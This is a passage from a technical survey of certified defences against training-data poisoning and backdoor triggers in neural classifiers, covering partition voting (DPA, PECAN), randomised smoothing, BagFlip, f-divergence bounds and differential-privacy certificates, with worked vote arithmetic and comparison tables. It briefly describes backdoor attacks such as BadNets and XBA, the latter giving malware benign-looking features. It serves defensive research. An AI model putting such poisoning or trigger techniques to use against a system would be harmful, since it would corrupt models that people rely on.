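Graphs have too few labels and edges to simply divide among many networks that vote. With 40% of the nodes in Cora-ML labelled, 281 networks would get about four labels each for seven classes. Even with 80 networks, the vote's accuracy without an attack fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN. Dividing the edges among more than 50 networks leaves almost no connections in each part. The networks then behave like MLPs, which edge poisoning cannot affect anyway.

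Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore let each network fill in its own part of the data. The network spreads its few labels to neighbouring nodes, adds its most confident predictions as labels, and predicts missing edges. It does this using only its own share of the labels or edges, so a poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote. They report much stronger guarantees than from dividing the data alone on several graphs, and call the method the first *effective* certificate against poisoned labels and edges for classifying nodes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) had already claimed the first certified defence against arbitrary changes to nodes, features and edges.

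## Smoothing, partitioning and differential privacy under the same threats

The majority vote that certifies graph networks also works for other data. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed it in *Deep Partition Aggregation* as a defence against attackers who insert, delete or replace training examples. Unlike interval methods, the vote needs no gradient clipping to certify against these attackers, because the proof depends only on how many networks the poison can reach.

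### Counting votes

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) divides the training examples into k parts, one for each network. It assigns each example to a part with a hash function, which turns the example's contents into a number. (For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.) Since the part depends only on the example itself, an attacker who inserts examples can't move the clean ones from one part to another.

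Suppose 60 of 100 networks vote for one class and 40 for another. An inserted or deleted example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two, so the attacker needs at least 10 such examples to produce a tie. DPA gives ties to the class with the lower number, so the prediction survives 10 changes if the winning class has the lower number and 9 if it doesn't. A replaced example may move to a different part, so it counts as a deletion plus an insertion, and five replacements could produce the tie.

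The count holds for any length of training. Levine and Feizi also sort each part before training and fix the random seeds, so the original order of the data makes no difference.

The price is accuracy, because each network sees only a small share of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half the test images are still certified as correct:

| Data set | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
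|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

With 3,000 networks, each learns from about 20 handwritten digits and is right only half the time. Their combined vote is still right on 93% of the test images, presumably because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. Photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, and on CIFAR-10 using more networks lowered the accuracy and weakened the certificate. Training all 3,000 networks on the digits one after another would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor, but they can be trained in parallel.

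If the attacker can only flip labels, each voting network can learn from all the images while using only its own share of the labels. Levine and Feizi first train a shared feature extractor without labels, then train the voting networks on its output. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, the vote was correct on 89% of the test images, and for half of the test images it was guaranteed to stay correct with up to 392 flipped labels. This guarantee assumes clean images, because an attacker who could also alter images would influence the shared extractor and, through it, every network.

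Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtain stronger guarantees from the same data by letting each example contribute to several networks in a fixed pattern. There may be little room for further improvement. If a network needs m examples to learn a task, N examples are enough for N/m networks, and their vote can withstand at most N/(2m) changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the amount of poison that any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of that limit, provided that they use the most data-efficient learner.

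### Whether a vote can resist a trigger

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues write that partitioning methods cannot reason about backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) claims that these methods do protect against backdoors, assuming that the trigger fails on models trained without poisoned data. The two groups of researchers expect a certificate to guarantee different things.

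DPA certifies each test input as given. If a photograph already carries a trigger, the certificate proves that the poison did not change the answer for that photograph. A backdoor certificate, as defined for the retinal scans, must prove that the answer stays acceptable for every input in the trigger set V(x).

Suppose the vote on the original photograph is 60 to 40, and the trigger changes five votes even among networks trained on clean data. The vote on the altered photograph is then 55 to 45, and five inserted examples are enough for a tie. A certificate for nine or ten inserted examples, computed from the original photograph, would not apply to the altered one. The trigger alone does not change the prediction, as the assumption requires, but it reduces the margin from 20 votes to 10.

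A white square in the corner of a photograph plausibly has no effect on clean networks, since nothing in clean data connects the square with a class. This is less plausible for malware. *PECAN* describes a backdoor attack called XBA that gives malicious programs the feature values a detector treats as the strongest evidence of harmless software. Such a trigger could sway even a clean model. *PECAN* also reports breaking DPA with XBA and with BadNets, an attack that uses patches. This does not contradict DPA's theorem, which does not cover votes that the trigger changes by itself.

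*PECAN*'s own method replaces the assumption with a proof. It trains its networks on separate parts of the data, as DPA does, then applies a test-time certificate to each network for the whole trigger set. A network abstains if the certificate fails. Because the trigger might turn an abstaining network's vote into a vote for the runner-up, the method counts every abstention that way. The number of insertions and deletions it can certify is therefore half of

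certified votes for the winner − certified votes for the runner-up − abstentions,

with the same adjustment for ties as in DPA. If 80 networks are certified for the right class, 12 for the runner-up and 8 abstain, the result is 30. In the 60-to-40 vote, ten abstentions among the 60 would leave no room for any poison.

The experiments use CROWN-IBP, a convex relaxation, for the test-time certificate. The method therefore avoids relaxation only during training, where the repeated-variable effect is worst. At test time each network's weights are known, so the relaxation doesn't have to handle parameter intervals.

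*PECAN* reports results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the malware dataset EMBER. It lowered the average success rate of BadNets from 90.24% to 0.67% and that of XBA from 66.37% to 2.19%. These rates were measured against two known attacks and are not certified, but the method also gives a certificate for each prediction. The claim by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues therefore holds for DPA alone but not for partitioning in general, since *PECAN* appeared in 2023, two years before their journal version.

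Another option, used by Hammoudeh and Lowd's FPA, which *PECAN* discusses, is to divide the features rather than the examples among the networks. A patch of nine pixels in a fixed position then affects at most nine networks, however many training images contain it. *PECAN* points out that FPA cannot handle patches that change position from one image to the next.

### Hiding the poison in noise

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote, but among models trained on randomly altered copies of the data. If the random changes are large compared with the attacker's, the clean and poisoned training sets produce similar copies and therefore similar votes. The proof bounds how far the votes can differ.

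*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) illustrates the calculation with four possible random copies. Their probabilities are 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% with clean data, and 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% with poisoned data. Suppose models trained on copies of the clean data give the right answer 95% of the time. In the worst case, all the errors occur on the fourth copy, which poisoning makes four times as likely. The 5% of wrong answers then becomes 20%, and the right answer still wins with 80%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, guarantees that no other arrangement of the errors is worse.

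The first smoothing methods are now mostly of historical interest. Rosenfeld and colleagues flipped training labels at random. For linear classifiers, they could calculate the outcome of the vote directly, without training any noisy models, so their guarantee has no chance of error. On CIFAR-10, it covered 175 flipped labels for half the test images, compared with 392 for the method Levine and Feizi introduced soon afterwards. On MNIST, Rosenfeld and colleagues' method had an ordinary accuracy below 60% and a guarantee against fewer than 200 flips, compared with 94% and 645 for Levine and Feizi's.

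RAB, which Weber and colleagues first published in 2020, adds Gaussian noise to every training image. Its guarantee holds up to a certain straight-line distance between the entire clean and poisoned training sets, so moving m images by a distance of 1 each counts as a distance of √m. Levine and Feizi report that its largest certificate for telling 1s from 7s covers changes to two pixels in a training set of 13,007 images.

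BagFlip trains each model on a small "bag" of examples drawn at random, so most bags contain little or no poison. To mask any poison that remains, it randomly changes features and labels in the bag, and features in the test input. The attacker may change up to s features or labels in each of up to r training examples, and up to s features of the test input, but may not insert or delete examples. This budget suits small patches because it does not limit how much a pixel's value may change.

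For BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues had to group an enormous number of possible bags by how much more likely poisoning makes them, and some of the probabilities were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. According to *PECAN*, BagFlip takes hours to compute a certificate that *PECAN* computes in seconds. A more general method from 2026 reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly with less computation.

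### Bags and noise for other distances

That method comes from Rose and Oprea (2026), *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. It assumes separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each input moves, how much each label changes, and how far the test input moves. An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Rose and Oprea bound the divergence between the random copies of clean and poisoned data, then solve a small convex problem to check whether a difference within that bound could change the winner.

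Suppose an attacker moves 600 of 60,000 training examples and the test input, each by a straight-line distance of up to 1. Each model trains on a bag of 50 examples, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. A bag has a 61% chance of containing no poisoned examples, a 31% chance of containing one and an 8% chance of containing two. Total variation, the simplest f-divergence, is the most that the probability of any answer can change. It is about 20, 28 and 34 percentage points for these three kinds of bag. Even a clean bag allows 20 points because the trigger still changes the test input. The probability-weighted average over all bags is 23 points. With two classes, an answer that has 80% of the votes therefore keeps at least 57% and still wins.

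Without bags, the noise would have to mask all 600 altered examples at once. The same formula then allows a change of almost 100 points, which is why RAB's certificates are so small.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and their guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence. In the backdoor experiments on digits, training images and test images could each move by a distance of 1, with labels unchanged. This limit allows the attacker to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change all 784 pixels by 0.036 each, but not to add a white 3 × 3 patch to a black background, which is a distance of 3.

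For the digits 1 and 7, certified backdoor accuracy stayed above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images, about 260 of them. This is a large gain over RAB, which certified nothing useful once the attacker could alter more than 0.5%. But a certified accuracy near 45% has little practical value, because always answering "1" would do about as well.

In the experiments without triggers, noise helped only against small changes. On MNIST, the certificate was much stronger than plain bagging's when the attacker could change each image by a distance of up to 1, but almost the same when the limit was 2. Plain bagging's certificate already covers an attacker who replaces the chosen examples with anything, so at a limit of 2 the noise adds hardly any protection. Random label flips improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes.

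### Guarantees from private training

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a random procedure. If P(B) is the probability of some result B with the original data and P′(B) its probability after a permitted change to the data, the guarantee has the form

P′(B) ≤ c × P(B) + d

for every B, where c is a factor and d a small extra allowance. The same inequality limits poisoning. If c = 1.5 and d = 0.01 for everything the attacker may do, and 20% of the votes are wrong without an attack, at most 31% are wrong with one.

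A single pair of c and d loses information when a procedure has many random steps. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest possible d for every c. Existing software can combine the profiles of different steps, so random training and random noise on the test input can be certified as one procedure against a backdoor attacker.

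They apply this to DP-SGD, a standard method of private training. At each step, DP-SGD draws a random batch, scales down any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. It adds enough noise to make the effects of inserted examples hard to distinguish from chance, whereas Abstract Gradient Training computes bounds that contain all the effects those examples could have.

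The attacker may insert or delete up to R examples. Saxena and colleagues check each split into insertions and deletions separately, such as three insertions and seven deletions when R = 10, because a single bound for all splits would be looser. For DP-SGD, they prove that their training certificate is the best possible for a method that uses only the vote shares and the random procedure. They also report that an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues (2023) does not account for how the poison's influence grows with R, so some older figures for private training may be too high.

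The framework also offers another way to combine DPA with triggers. Choosing one of N networks at random gives an R/N chance of choosing one that R inserted or deleted examples have reached. If noise on the test input has an allowance of d for a given c, the allowance for both together is

R/N + (1 − R/N) × d.

With 100 networks, 10 inserted examples and d = 0.2 at c = 1, this comes to 0.28, so in a two-class task an answer with 80% of the votes would keep at least 52%.

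The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. As with the retinal scans, the certificate assumes that the pretraining data was clean. Saxena and colleagues trained with DP-SGD for eight passes through MNIST and ten through CIFAR-10, and compared the results with DPA, which split the data into 100 or more parts. In other MNIST tests, the attacker could move R training images a limited distance and the test image by 0.2. The main text gives the certified accuracies only as curves. More passes through the data weaken the certificate, as they do for interval methods.

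### What the budgets allow one to compare

The table sets these methods beside the two main interval methods:

| Method | Guarantee | Networks | Changes to training data | Trigger | Change to training | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | certain | 1 | up to n examples per batch, with inputs or labels changed or whole examples replaced | limit per pixel | clipping, for replaced examples only | electricity use (2 million examples), retinal scans and others |
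| FullCert | certain | 1 | all inputs slightly, no labels | limit per feature | none | Two-Moons, digits 1 and 7 |
| Levine and Feizi | certain | 50 to 3,000 | insertions and deletions, any label | none | separate parts | MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs |
| *PECAN* | certain | one per part | insertions and deletions, any label | limited number of features, or a limited distance | separate parts, certified training | MNIST, CIFAR-10, EMBER |
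| Rose and Oprea | 99.9% confidence | 1,000 to 10,000 | limited number of examples, with inputs and labels changed | limited distance | random bags and noise | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Saxena and colleagues | high confidence | many | insertions and deletions, or a limited distance | straight-line distance | noisy gradients, or separate parts | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |

The interval methods certify one network, and Abstract Gradient Training can certify numerical predictions such as a steering angle. The other methods certify a vote, so they need classes to vote on, and the operator has to run many networks for each prediction.

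Several methods have results for the digits 1 and 7, but their attack budgets differ too much to rank them. FullCert certified 60% of the test images when every pixel of every image could change by 0.0001. Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% when about 260 images could change much more. A special version of Levine and Feizi's vote certified 95.5% with 5,952 flipped labels, or 46% of the total. Presumably the images form two clear groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which digit each group represents.

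DPA gives no certificate against FullCert's attacker, who can alter the training data of every network in the vote. But if the winning class leads by a few votes, DPA's prediction withstands a single replaced image, which FullCert does not cover. Voting has a clear advantage against a small number of arbitrary insertions because its certificate does not weaken as training gets longer.

Noise is a more direct rival to FullCert, because both can cover tiny changes to all the data. If pixels run from 0 to 1, FullCert's attacker moves the whole training set by a straight-line distance of at most

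√(13,007 × 784) × 0.0001 ≈ 0.32,

which is less than the effect of turning one pixel from black to white. Even RAB's two-pixel certificate is large enough to cover these changes, although it applies to a vote of noisy models. FullCert's advantage on this data is therefore that it gives a certain guarantee for a single network, and not that it withstands more poison.

A trigger limited to 0.009 per pixel, the level at which results for the retinal scans fell below 50%, can move an image a straight-line distance of at most 0.25. Rose and Oprea's digit experiments allowed triggers a distance of up to 1, which includes all changes of up to 0.25 and many larger ones. But handwritten digits are easier to classify than scans, and neither of the 2026 papers includes Abstract Gradient Training in its main experiments. A fair comparison would require running the methods on the same images with the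 same limits on poison and trigger.
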